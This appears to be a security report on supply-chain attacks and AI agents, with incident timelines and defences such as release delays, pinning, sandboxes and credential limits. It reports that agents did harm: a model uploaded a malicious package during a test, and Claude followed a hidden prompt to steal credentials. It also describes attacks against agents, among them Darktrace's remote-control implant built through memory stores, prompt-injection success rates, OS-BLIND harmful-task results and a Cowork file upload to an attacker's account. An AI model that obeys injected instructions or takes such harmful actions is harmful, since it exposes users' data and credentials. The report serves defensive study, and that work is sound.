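The Nx attackers gained little from their victims' agents, but they gave each agent only one request and could not correct one that searched the wrong folder. An attacker who can read the results and send further instructions might gain more.

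Agents can also cause this kind of harm without a criminal directing them. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a 2026 security test that had internet access by mistake.

### Darktrace's laboratory attack

In November 2026, the security company Darktrace described a test in which an attacker gave Claude Code a series of orders. The test began with a compromised machine and stolen Claude credentials, so it concerns what an intruder could do after breaking in. Darktrace had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*.

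Anthropic's platform offers memory stores, which are collections of text files that agents use to keep information between sessions. Darktrace's researchers used one to exchange messages with the compromised machine. They wrote a task there in plain English, and Claude Code read it, carried it out with its approval prompts switched off, and wrote back the result. The researchers then wrote the next task.

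The agent took nine tasks to get a 1 GB file out of a simulated company network. It found a password in a file share that required no login, worked out which employee's account the password belonged to, and used that account to download the file. It then uploaded the file to Anthropic's own file service.

The agent did much better than those in the Nx attack, but under easier conditions. A person read every result before choosing the next step, and the simulated network had a usable password left exposed. One successful demonstration also can't show how often the technique would work. A human intruder with the same backdoor could have found that password with ordinary tools, though the agent saved the intruder from having to choose and type the commands.

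The traffic was more unusual because every task and result passed through the address that Claude Code already uses to reach its model. A firewall that allowed Claude Code would also have allowed the attack. Ordinary malware hides in trusted services too. Shai-Hulud, for example, uploads stolen data to GitHub. But a company can block GitHub on a machine that doesn't need it, while blocking Claude Code's connection to its model would stop Claude Code from working.

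An attacker who hides behind an agent may still be detected. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, says the attacker's activity would look nothing like the agent's usual work. For example, a Claude Code process that suddenly uploads a gigabyte might stand out. Darktrace has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software that looks for unusual behaviour, but the reasoning is sound.

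The method also depends on the platform and the type of credential. A standard API key gave access to the memory stores, but OAuth credentials did not; a program receives these when its user signs in. Darktrace has not reproduced the attack on another company's platform, though Bazalgette notes that OpenAI has an equivalent file-upload service.

### Long sessions without supervision

People sometimes leave agents to work for hours, and there may be nobody watching the screen when something goes wrong. The lack of supervision adds little for an attacker who already has malware on the machine, because a backdoor like LiteLLM's keeps running without an agent.

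Long sessions matter more when the attacker can only supply text. An agent that works longer reads more pages, messages and files, any of which could contain a malicious instruction. If one page in a thousand carried text that would take over the agent, an agent that read 500 pages would have about a 39% chance of meeting at least one of them. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for the example, and the true rate is unknown, but the risk grows with the amount of material read even if the model is quite resistant.

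### From hostile text to real actions

Hostile text can lead an agent to do more than install packages. Anthropic points out that any web page, document or advertisement could carry malicious instructions to a browser agent. The agent can then fill in forms, click buttons or download files.

Ding and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the user makes a harmless request and the danger appears only as the agent carries it out. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 tasks on a Linux desktop inside a virtual machine. In 159 tasks, the agent encounters something dangerous, such as a phishing page or a fake pop-up. In the other 141, the task looks normal but carrying it out does harm. For example, an agent might forward a document without noticing that it contains passwords, or set up a project by running a malicious script.

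The researchers ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if the agent did harm in any run. The harm had to actually occur within the test, so an agent that opened a phishing page but left without entering any personal information counted as safe.

| System | All 300 tasks | Malware deployment (32 tasks) | Code injection (13 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.0% | 28.1% | 69.2% |
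| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 dividing up the work | 92.7% | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Most of the open-source agents did harm on more than 90% of the tasks. None of them ever explicitly refused.

These rates count a task if any of its three runs was harmful, so they are higher than a user would see in a single attempt. Opus did harm at least once on 144 tasks and in all three runs on 89, so its average rate for a single run was between about 36% and 42%, which is still high for requests that any user might make.

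The code injection tasks are the closest to a supply chain attack. Both Claude models read the project's README, trusted it, and ran the setup scripts without looking inside them. Opus opened a suspicious script attached to an email and recognised it as malicious, but it didn't check the script when it belonged to a tidy project with a well-written guide. There were only 13 of these tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests also trusted setup guides too readily.

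When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered once they had started. Dividing a task into small steps made attacks more likely to succeed. An instruction to type a name or click a button gives a model little reason for suspicion. In a repeat of 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when it worked alone, attacks succeeded 27.9% of the time with the original request and 79.1% of the time when Sonnet received the same work as a list of steps.

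Extra protection helped some systems more than others. On 50 tasks where Opus had done harm in every run, adding an instruction to check for danger cut its rate of harm from 100% to 50%, but cut Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a separate monitoring system, cut one open-source agent's rate from 100% to 24% on the same tasks, but it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks in another test.

OS-BLIND is more useful for showing how a harmless request can lead an agent to run harmful code than for estimating how often that happens today. The Claude models it tested date from 2025, and the researchers stopped each one after 15 steps. Many tasks concerned harassment, misinformation or gambling sites, which have little to do with compromised software.

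### Do newer models resist prompt injection?

Prompt injection tests measure something narrower, because the attacker's text usually asks for something the user didn't want. Their results depend heavily on the setting. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injection in a restricted coding test, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat.

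The desktop figures suggest that some cases were much easier to exploit than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in more than 78.6% of cases within eight attempts. Reaching 78.6% actually took far more attempts, and attacks had still failed in more than a fifth of cases after 200.

Later models did better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 scenarios that Anthropic used to test Opus 5 as a browser agent. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

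Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

These browser results are encouraging, but they don't establish the rate for a desktop agent, which can also open a terminal, read local files and carry information from one application to another. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic had published an injection test for computer use.

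A model that passed every injection test could still run a malicious setup script, because the user asked it to set up the project. Injection tests measure whether an agent keeps to the user's task, so they should be read alongside OS-BLIND, which measures whether the agent detects that the task has become dangerous.

Attackers who already have code on the machine may also give the agent direct orders, as in the Nx attack, but the agent may refuse. Refusals may be less reliable when the agent uses a graphical program. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 helped with some kinds of misuse in graphical programs that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. The newer Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared in Claude Code and computer-use tests. Anthropic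 ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so customers might see more refusals.

### One compromise in four settings

Suppose attackers have poisoned a library that extracts text from PDF invoices. Their code runs whenever a program uses the library, and it can change the text the library returns. The damage depends on where the library runs and what acts on that text.

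| | Library in a container | Library on a workstation | Coding agent that asks before acting | Computer-use agent with standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker read? | Files and secrets inside the container | The user's files and saved keys | The same, plus the agent's session | The same, plus what is visible in open applications |
| What can the attacker change? | The container's files, and anything its credentials allow | The user's files, projects and startup settings | The same with code; with text alone, only what the user approves | The same with code; with text alone, anything the agent can do in files and signed-in applications |
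| What can the attacker approve? | Nothing on the user's desktop | Ordinary dialogs on Windows; usually nothing on a Mac | Nothing with text alone, but code can change the agent's settings | Ordinary dialogs, including another program's request for permission |
| What still needs administrator rights? | Full control of the host machine, which normally also takes a flaw or a careless setting | Remote login, system services and other users' files | The same as on the workstation | The same as on the workstation |

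A container limits the damage only if the user keeps valuable credentials out of it. The LiteLLM malware could spread from one container across a cluster when it found a token with enough permissions. Compromising a container that holds a company's payment key can do more harm than compromising a workstation that holds nothing important.

The coding agent's approval prompts protect against instructions in the library's text but not against its hidden code. If the developer lets the agent run a script that reads the invoices, the hidden code runs with the developer's rights, just as it would without the agent. But if the library's text contains an instruction to upload a folder, the agent should ask before following it, and the developer can refuse.

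This protection disappears if developers approve everything out of habit, and software flaws can also bypass it. Check Point found two flaws in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852) that let settings in a malicious project run commands or redirect the agent's requests before the user had agreed to anything. Opening the project in Claude Code was enough, according to IT-Online. The attacker could steal the developer's API key this way and, in a shared workspace, use it to read, change or delete colleagues' files.

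Of the four settings, only the computer-use agent with standing permission could let false text lead directly to a payment. The library might return an invoice with a note that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent acts on the note, it can open the accounting package and enter the attacker's account number. A careful model might detect the fraud, and the bank might ask for confirmation on the user's phone. But the attacker doesn't need administrator rights or any code written for that accounting package.

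Administrator rights are therefore a poor measure of the danger. Requiring them mainly protects the operating system and other people's accounts on the same computer, not the developer's own files and signed-in services.

### When does the agent make the compromise worse?

Control of the whole computer adds the most to a compromise when the attacker can at first only supply text for the agent to read. If the agent acts without asking, one false sentence can lead it to install a package, send a message or change a payment. The claim that agents amplify compromises is strongest in these cases, although most of the evidence still comes from laboratories.

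The agent also makes a compromise worse when it has access that other code on the same machine lacks, such as a Mac's screen permissions. The same is true if someone runs an agent on an otherwise empty virtual machine and connects the agent to a company's email and calendar. Malware on that machine would find almost nothing on the disk, so the agent would be the most valuable target.

The claim that an agent's control of the whole computer makes a compromise worse is weak for the thefts that make up most of the recorded cases. Those attackers wanted keys and tokens stored in predictable places, which a short script can collect. On a workstation with an unrestricted user account, adding an agent barely changes what such a script can steal.

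An agent can be less useful to an attacker than plain code. In the Nx attack, the malware was already running with the user's full rights, but some of the agents refused its requests or couldn't search outside the project's folder.

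## Would pinning, waiting or signing have stopped these attacks?

Waiting would have helped most. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have protected users from four of the five attacks compared below, because someone found each malicious release within hours. Pinning would have protected people who already had a safe version and stayed on it. Signing would have helped much less, since attackers often published through the projects' own release systems.

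The table assumes each defence was active wherever it could apply, including for packages that an editor or agent fetches in the background. "Would reduce" means the defence would have protected only some users, or only under the condition given.

| Defence | LiteLLM | TanStack | Tensorlake | cline@2.3.0 | Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version with a hash | Would stop: projects keep their safe version | Would stop: projects keep their safe version | Would stop: projects keep their safe version | Would stop: users keep their safe version | Would reduce: attackers altered an earlier version too |
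| One-day release delay | Would stop: PyPI blocked the releases in under three hours | Would stop: a researcher reported them within half an hour | Would stop: researchers found it in 11 minutes | Would stop: it was available for about 8 hours | Would reduce: the editor would need its own delay |
| Install hooks disabled | Would not stop: the code ran on import or when Python started | Would stop: npm 12 refuses the Git dependency that held the hook | Would stop: the malware needed a hook | Would stop: a hook was the only change | Would not stop: the code ran when the editor loaded it |
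| Trusted publishing, no stored tokens | Would reduce: no token to steal, but attackers could misuse the workflow | Would not stop: TanStack already used it | Would not stop: the project's own workflow published the malware | Would reduce: no token to steal, but attackers could misuse the workflow | Would not stop: attackers changed the marketplace's copy |
| Attestations checked before installation | Would reduce: a direct upload has none, which matters only if normal releases do | Would not stop: the attestations were valid | Would not stop: the genuine workflow built the package | Would reduce: a token upload has none, which matters only if normal releases do | Would reduce: the editor would have to require Anthropic's signature |
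| Complete revocation after the first theft | Would stop: Aqua left TeamPCP a working credential | Would not stop: the attack began with a proposed change | Would reduce: it helps only if attackers used a credential already known to be stolen | Would stop: Cline revoked the wrong token | Would stop: Cursor missed the publishing credential |

### One day in numbers

Suppose a malicious version stays available for *T* hours and a release delay lasts *D* hours. People who use the delay can install the version only during the last *T* − *D* hours. If *T* is shorter than *D*, they can't install it at all.

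| Case | Time | Share of a 24-hour delay | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, until detection | 11 minutes | 0.8% | 23 h 49 min |
| LiteLLM, by the company's count | 40 minutes | 2.8% | 23 h 20 min |
| LiteLLM, by PyPI's count | 2 h 32 min | 10.6% | 21 h 28 min |
| cline@2.3.0 | about 8 hours | 33% | about 16 h |
| Claude Code extension | 11 h 8 min | 46% | 12 h 52 min |

Both figures for LiteLLM's exposure are far below 24 hours, so the disagreement between them doesn't matter here. The malicious version was six minutes old when Callum McMahon's editor fetched it. For TanStack, guidance in the GitHub Advisory Database was to treat any machine that installed an affected version on 11 May as compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. A one-day delay would have covered nearly all of that period.

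It is harder to judge whether a delay would have stopped the extension attack. A package manager's delay doesn't apply to an editor's marketplace, and the attackers replaced files in Cursor's cache. If an editor counted the delay from a version's original release date, an altered copy of an older version could pass. The delay would have to restart whenever the file changed.

Some attacks last longer than a day. The fake torchtriton package affected PyTorch's users for about five days in 2022. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have left about four days of exposure, waiting three days would have left about two, and waiting a week would have left none.

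A waiting period restarts with each new version, so attackers can't get past it by publishing a harmless version first. The Mastra attackers published one 18 hours before the malicious version, though they may not have done so to get around a delay. A package that looks harmless for days and then downloads malware from the attacker's server would be more effective. A delay would help against that only if scanners recognised the downloader.

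### The cost of waiting

Some fake packages remain available for months. On 27 October 2025 the security company Safety found a copy of Claude Code on npm with three extra files that intercepted the user's prompts and login data. MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025) reports that the package had first appeared in August and had gone through 19 versions by then. It was therefore at least 57 days old, so even a month's wait before installing new releases would not have blocked the older versions.

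However, few people installed it. npm had recorded 207 downloads when Safety wrote its report and 435 when npm removed the package, and researchers probably made some of those. The two malicious LiteLLM versions had more than 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours. A release delay works better against hijacked popular packages than against obscure imitations, and the hijacked packages reach far more people.

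Waiting also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a library, a one-day delay gives them another day. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, waits three days before proposing ordinary updates but proposes security updates immediately. npm now lets users exempt packages from its delay and warns them when the delay blocks a security fix. Exemptions need care, because a user who exempts a popular package loses the delay's protection if attackers hijack that package.

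A delay also works only if someone finds the malware before the delay ends. If nobody installed or inspected new releases during that time, every malicious version would still reach its victims, a day later.

### Who finds malicious releases?

Security companies found most of the malicious releases in these cases, often with automatic scanners. Endor Labs' scanner flagged the SANDWORM_MODE packages within five minutes, and researchers caught Tensorlake's release within 11 minutes. An outside researcher reported the TanStack attack. Phorion found the altered Claude Code extension only after it had been available for hours. The main exception is LiteLLM, where McMahon found the malware because a bug in it froze his computer.

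These cases are not a fair sample because they are well known. Scanners check npm and PyPI constantly, and their makers publish their successes, while malware that nobody has found is missing from the record. Still, the cases weaken the objection that a delay merely lets cautious users use careless ones as test subjects, because a scanner can examine a package without any victim installing it.

npm now does some of this work itself. In July 2026 it began to scan new packages before anyone can install them, which usually takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm can then publish the package, block it or hold it for a person to review.

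In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes npm's new scan but doubts how much it will catch, since GitHub's existing technology had left hundreds of malicious packages available every day. The infected dforge-mcp release in September and Tensorlake's in October support that doubt, because both reached the registry after npm had introduced the scan. Outside researchers needed only a few more minutes to find Tensorlake's malware, so users who wait a day before installing a release benefit from many scanners instead of one.

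### Exact versions and hashes

Pinning a package to a version, say 1.80.0, protects against a malicious update because the package manager will not install anything newer. Adding a hash, which is a fingerprint of the file's contents, also protects against someone replacing the file behind that version. The package manager calculates the fingerprint of the file it downloads and rejects the file if it does not match the hash.

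A version tag offers no such protection because attackers can hijack it, as they did with Trivy's tags. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM afterwards pinned all its GitHub components and planned to use verified hashes throughout its build system.

A lock file protects only installations that use it, so the version limit in McMahon's own project didn't cover the MCP server that his editor started. Pinning can also preserve a malicious version, because someone who first installed dforge-mcp during its 36 minutes of exposure would have recorded that version in the lock file. No security advisory had appeared when CloudSEK published its analysis on 20 September, so a tool that compares lock files with known problems wouldn't have flagged it.

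Coding agents can also undo a pin. Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, describes an agent told to repair a broken build. If the agent deletes the lock file and generates a new one from loose version rules, it may install a release that nobody on the project has reviewed. A person can make the same mistake, but an agent may make it as a routine step in a long task.

The security company Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). The developer figure is about 12 a day, not counting transitive dependencies. Bloom sells protection to the companies it studied, so they may not be typical. But at anything near that rate, a developer can't check every package by hand, and setting a delay in the package manager is more practical.

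### Blocking install hooks

Blocking install hooks would have stopped three of the five attacks. In the TanStack attack, the hook was in a separate package on GitHub, which the infected packages listed as an optional dependency. npm 12 blocks hooks in such packages and, by default, doesn't fetch dependencies from Git.

npm 12 became available on 8 July 2026, as reported by Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. The worm that spread from keyv less than a month later still used a preinstall hook in every infected package. It reached more than 1,280 packages, so many developers and build machines must have been using older versions of npm or other tools that still ran hooks.

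Attackers can also write malicious code that runs only when someone uses the package, as they did with dforge-mcp and the first malicious LiteLLM version. If most users upgrade to npm 12, attackers will probably do this more often. Hook-blocking still helps on machines that download a package without running it, such as a build machine that only checks the code's formatting.

### Trusted publishing and the abandoned names

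Trusted publishing removes the stored token that attackers used against LiteLLM and Cline, but attackers can still misuse the trusted workflow itself. In May 2026, attackers used TanStack's workflow to publish 84 malicious versions. Three months earlier, The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) had argued that universal use of trusted publishing would almost eliminate the problem.

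The same thing happened to Red Hat, which sells business software built on Linux. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that on 1 June attackers used the short-lived credentials of a compromised build system to publish malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds. Trusted publishing makes credentials harder to steal and reuse later, but it can't protect a project from malicious code that is already running in its release workflow.

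In October 2026, Bloom disclosed a different weakness, which let an attacker publish someone else's package without breaking into the project. To set up trusted publishing on npm, a maintainer names the GitHub repository and workflow file that may release the package. npm recorded the repository's name, such as "ana-dev/resize". GitHub also gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes these numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

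If Ana changes her account name from "ana-dev" to "ana-labs", a stranger could register the old name, create a repository called "resize" and add a workflow file with the expected name. npm would then accept the stranger's releases as Ana's. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and repositories, and it worked.

Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that attackers could have taken over this way. Together they had more than a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each. GitHub permanently retires some popular repository names when an owner's account changes, but Bloom says its count excludes them.

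The flaw affected only trusted publishing setups that had never been used to publish a release, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). A package could become vulnerable if its maintainer set up trusted publishing, kept releasing by hand and later renamed the account. The number of vulnerable packages is more surprising than the flaw itself, because it means many projects had granted permission to publish and then forgotten about it.

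GitHub confirmed Bloom's report on 9 June and announced the fix on 2 October. A new setup now expires unless it is used to publish a release within 48 hours. According to npm's documentation, the first release binds the setup to the repository's "immutable identity", so someone who later takes over the old name can't use the setup. An attacker would have to claim an abandoned name within 48 hours of the setup and before the first release, which is unlikely.

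GitHub's statement doesn't explain whether GitHub also bound older setups that had already published, though The Hacker News' account suggests that those were never vulnerable. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. It also says npm's connection to GitLab, another service for storing code, had the same weakness. The new expiry rule probably covers GitLab too, because npm's documentation applies it to trusted publishers in general.

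### A person approves the release

npm's staged publishing addresses the problem that TanStack and Red Hat had. The workflow uploads a new version to a queue, and a maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication before anyone can install it. TanStack's maintainers would have found 84 unexpected versions waiting there after a build that had failed. They would have had good reason to reject them.

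Since 3 September, new trusted publishing setups can stage releases by default, but maintainers have to enable direct publishing separately. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends allowing only staging, and npm disables the approval button until its malware scan finishes. Setups from before 20 May keep their direct publishing rights, so projects that use them gain nothing until a maintainer changes the settings.

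GitHub can also require a second person to approve the workflow before it publishes. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* notes that this works only if the approver uses a different account from the one the attacker stole, and the attacker can't first remove the rule. It therefore does little for a project with one maintainer. With staged publishing, the same maintainer can approve a release, but an attacker would still need access to the maintainer's npm account as well as GitHub.

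The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, rates publishing from a maintainer's computer as the safest method for critical libraries with a small team. It recommends strong two-factor authentication and argues that a local release has fewer hidden parts than an automated build. That advice would have prevented the TanStack attack, but it puts more trust in one person's laptop and judgement. The attack on debug and chalk began when a maintainer was tricked by a phishing email into giving away their password and one-time code. A physical security key would be a better second factor because there is no code to type into a fake website.

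### What attestations can still reveal

A valid attestation doesn't show whether the build system was "behaving as intended", as StepSecurity pointed out after the TanStack attack. Attackers have also begun to automate the signing. Malware in an altered release of Nx Console, an editor extension, contained code to create valid attestations with stolen identity tokens, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026).

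A missing attestation can be more informative than a present one. If a project's earlier releases all have attestations and a new one does not, someone may have used a stolen token to bypass the build system, as in the second round of the Ultralytics attack. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog on JavaScript development, argues that attestations would not have helped with axios because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's session. That is right if the attacker could start the project's release workflow. An attacker who could only upload directly to npm would have produced a release without an attestation.

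Refusing every package without an attestation would block a lot of genuine software, because npm doesn't create attestations for private repositories or for packages built on CircleCI. If a project moves its builds from GitHub to CircleCI, it loses its attestations, and its users may not be able to tell that the reason is innocent.

People who do check an attestation should look at the repository it names. This would help with the flaw Bloom found, but only if they know the project's current address. The attacker's repository would have the project's old name, so it would match an old link in a tutorial.

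### Revoking every stolen credential

Aqua, Cline and Cursor each discovered a theft and began replacing credentials, but left the attackers with one that still worked. A complete response starts with listing every credential the intruder could have read. The company then revokes them all at the same time and tests that they no longer work. Cline would have learned from that test that it had revoked the wrong token.

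GitHub's new revocation tool can cancel all of a user's GitHub credentials in a company at once, but it doesn't cover npm, cloud and marketplace credentials that may be on the same laptop. Shai-Hulud's file-erasing monitor also complicates revocation. Wiz found that the May version shut itself down after 24 hours, but leaving a stolen token active for that long would give the thief plenty of time to use it.

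Short token lifetimes help when people make mistakes. Since October 2025, new npm tokens that can publish packages expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). A seven-day token that existed when Adnan Khan published his findings about Cline would have expired by the day before the attack. But a project that publishes automatically would have to replace such a token every week, so many projects will prefer the longer limit or trusted publishing.

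### Which defaults protect people now?

Many recent changes protect people without requiring them to learn about a setting, as InfoQ (2026) noted of GitHub's reforms. The dates for pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, come from Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any*.

| Tool or service | What happens by default | Since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 10 | Dependencies' install hooks don't run | January 2025 |
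| pnpm 11 | New versions become installable after 24 hours | April 2026 |
| npm 12 | Dependencies' install hooks don't run, and npm doesn't fetch dependencies from Git | July 2026 |
| Dependabot | Ordinary updates wait three days | July 2026 |
| npm registry | A malware scan comes before publication | July 2026 |

npm itself has offered a release delay since February 2026, but it is off by default. Someone who uses npm 12 without changing any settings is therefore protected from the hooks in the Tensorlake and Cline packages, but could still install a new release with malware that runs on import. Turning on the delay is probably the most valuable change such a person can make. None of these JavaScript defaults would help someone who installs LiteLLM from PyPI.

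GitHub also plans to block the build workflow trigger that started the TanStack attack. The block would apply to all public repositories from 2 December 2026, unless a project's policy allows the trigger.

LiteLLM now runs its tests and security scans separately from publishing, uses trusted publishing on PyPI and signs its releases. It also planned to wait before adopting new versions of its dependencies. These changes address the weaknesses that led to the March attack. Telnyx, another of TeamPCP's victims, also switched to trusted publishing.

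Extension marketplaces have changed less visibly. Cursor shut down, rebuilt and reopened its marketplace after the October attack, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. In May 2026, the malicious Nx Console version was available on Microsoft's marketplace for 11 minutes. The extension had more than 2.2 million installations, though the Nx team reported that the attack compromised only a few users. A one-day delay before automatic updates would have protected the other users without depending on such a fast response.

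### Official advice and reporting duties

Official advice largely matches the measures that would have worked. Cullen, of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends disabling install hooks where possible and replacing all exposed credentials. He also tells projects to keep untrusted code away from publishing credentials, which would have stopped LiteLLM's scanner from reading the project's PyPI token. After the first Shai-Hulud wave in September 2025, CISA told developers to pin packages to versions released before the outbreak.

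The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents within 24 hours of learning about them, starting on 11 September 2026. It doesn't apply to volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose. Early reports can help other companies find infected machines and replace stolen credentials, but all five malicious releases in the table could have reached users before such a report was due.

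## What limits the damage when an agent is compromised?

Isolation and tight control of credentials limit the damage most, as long as they apply where the malicious code runs. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts what a program can do. If a coding agent runs its commands in a sandbox, the restrictions also apply to any malicious package those commands install. They don't apply to a malicious editor extension, or to an MCP server that the editor starts separately.

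| Defence | Does it limit code that the agent's commands start? | Does it limit code that starts elsewhere on the computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the agent's commands | Yes | No |
| Network restrictions in that sandbox | Yes, except on permitted sites | No |
| Separate virtual machine | Yes | Only code inside the virtual machine |
| Secrets kept outside the agent's environment | Yes, the code can't read them | No |
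| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | Yes, a thief can do less with them | Yes, for the same reason |
| Approval prompts | Only until the user approves the command | No |
| Read-only settings and instruction files | Yes | No |

### What a sandbox covers

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox where they can change files only in the project's folder and temporary folders and have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The same limits apply to any program a command starts, including package managers and test runners, so a poisoned package's install hook would also run inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox has similar rules, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

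Both sandboxes normally let commands read most of the disk. Malware inside a sandbox could read the developer's SSH keys, although it would have trouble sending them anywhere. Users can prevent this by making chosen files unreadable. For example, a sample configuration in OpenAI's *Permissions* blocks access to .env files.

Windows had no built-in sandbox that suited a coding agent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI made one. An early version tried to block internet access by changing the settings programs use to connect, but a malicious program could ignore them. The current version runs the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts, and a firewall rule cuts one of those accounts off from the internet.

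A separate account normally can't read another user's personal folder, which would have protected the developer's keys. But the agent needs to read the developer's files, so OpenAI's setup gives the new accounts permission to read them. The firewall rule also doesn't affect an extension running under the developer's own account.

A virtual machine can provide a stronger barrier. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen to share. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them.

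However, some of Cowork's components run outside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out because they were hard to inspect inside it, broke when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes needed a database on the user's computer. Pluto Security, which analysed Cowork's files and logs, points out that browser control and computer use also take place on the real desktop. Anthropic discloses that the agent browses with the user's cookies and logins.

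A sandbox around the agent's commands would not have contained the LiteLLM malware on Callum McMahon's Mac, because his editor had started the MCP server that brought it in. Tensorlake's isolation did not contain its own infected library either.

A developer can instead put the editor, extensions, MCP servers and agent in one container or remote machine. This protects the laptop from all of them, but they can still attack one another. OpenAI warns that if someone turns off Codex's own sandbox inside such a container, a malicious project can steal anything in it, including the Codex login.

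Isolation can also hide an attack from the company's security software, which treats Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. Administrators can collect the virtual machine's logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

### Network limits and permitted sites

Blocking network access stops malware from sending out what it finds or downloading a second program. A complete block is often impractical because an agent that sets up a project has to download packages. Many sandboxes therefore allow connections only to approved sites.

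An attacker may also be able to use the sites an agent is allowed to reach. Cowork permitted connections to Anthropic's service, which it needs to reach the model. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to that service with the attacker's API key. The network filter approved the destination, and the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's session token.

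That fix covers only Anthropic's service. Pluto Security found that Cowork checks the names of other permitted sites, including GitHub, PyPI and npm, but doesn't decrypt the traffic. A list of permitted sites that includes GitHub could therefore let Shai-Hulud's uploads through. A filter that covered only web traffic would also have missed the fake torchtriton package, which sent out data disguised as address lookups.

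Even an imperfect network block can help when the user has unknowingly given the agent a harmful order. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's security emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and a hidden request to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated tests. Anthropic explains that its model safeguards rely on what the user wants, and here the user gave the instruction. Blocking the outside address would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the order.

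### Secrets and credentials

Malware can't steal a key from an environment that doesn't contain it. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a separate token for each session. This token has fewer permissions, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out.

The damage also depends on when secrets are present. Codex's cloud version first installs dependencies in a setup phase with network access. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. This protects the secrets from instructions that the agent reads later, but a malicious install hook would run during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available. A project that can install its packages without secrets should keep secrets out of the setup phase.

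Session logs can expose secrets outside the virtual machine. Pluto Security reports that any program on the computer could read the Cowork log files it examined, and that some records of the agent's actions remained after the user deleted the session. If the agent had opened a file containing a password, those records might also contain the password, and malware on the computer could read it without entering the virtual machine.

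When a task requires a credential, the developer can limit what the credential can access and how long it works. A stolen key that can only read one storage folder for an hour lets an attacker do much less damage than one that controls the whole cloud account. Both limits are necessary, because a powerful short-lived key may be able to create another key that lasts for months. The wfx-loot attackers used stolen cloud credentials in this way.

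These limits apply whether the key leaked through an agent, an extension or a package. A thief can still misuse the key while it works, as happened with TanStack's publishing token.

### Do people read approval prompts?

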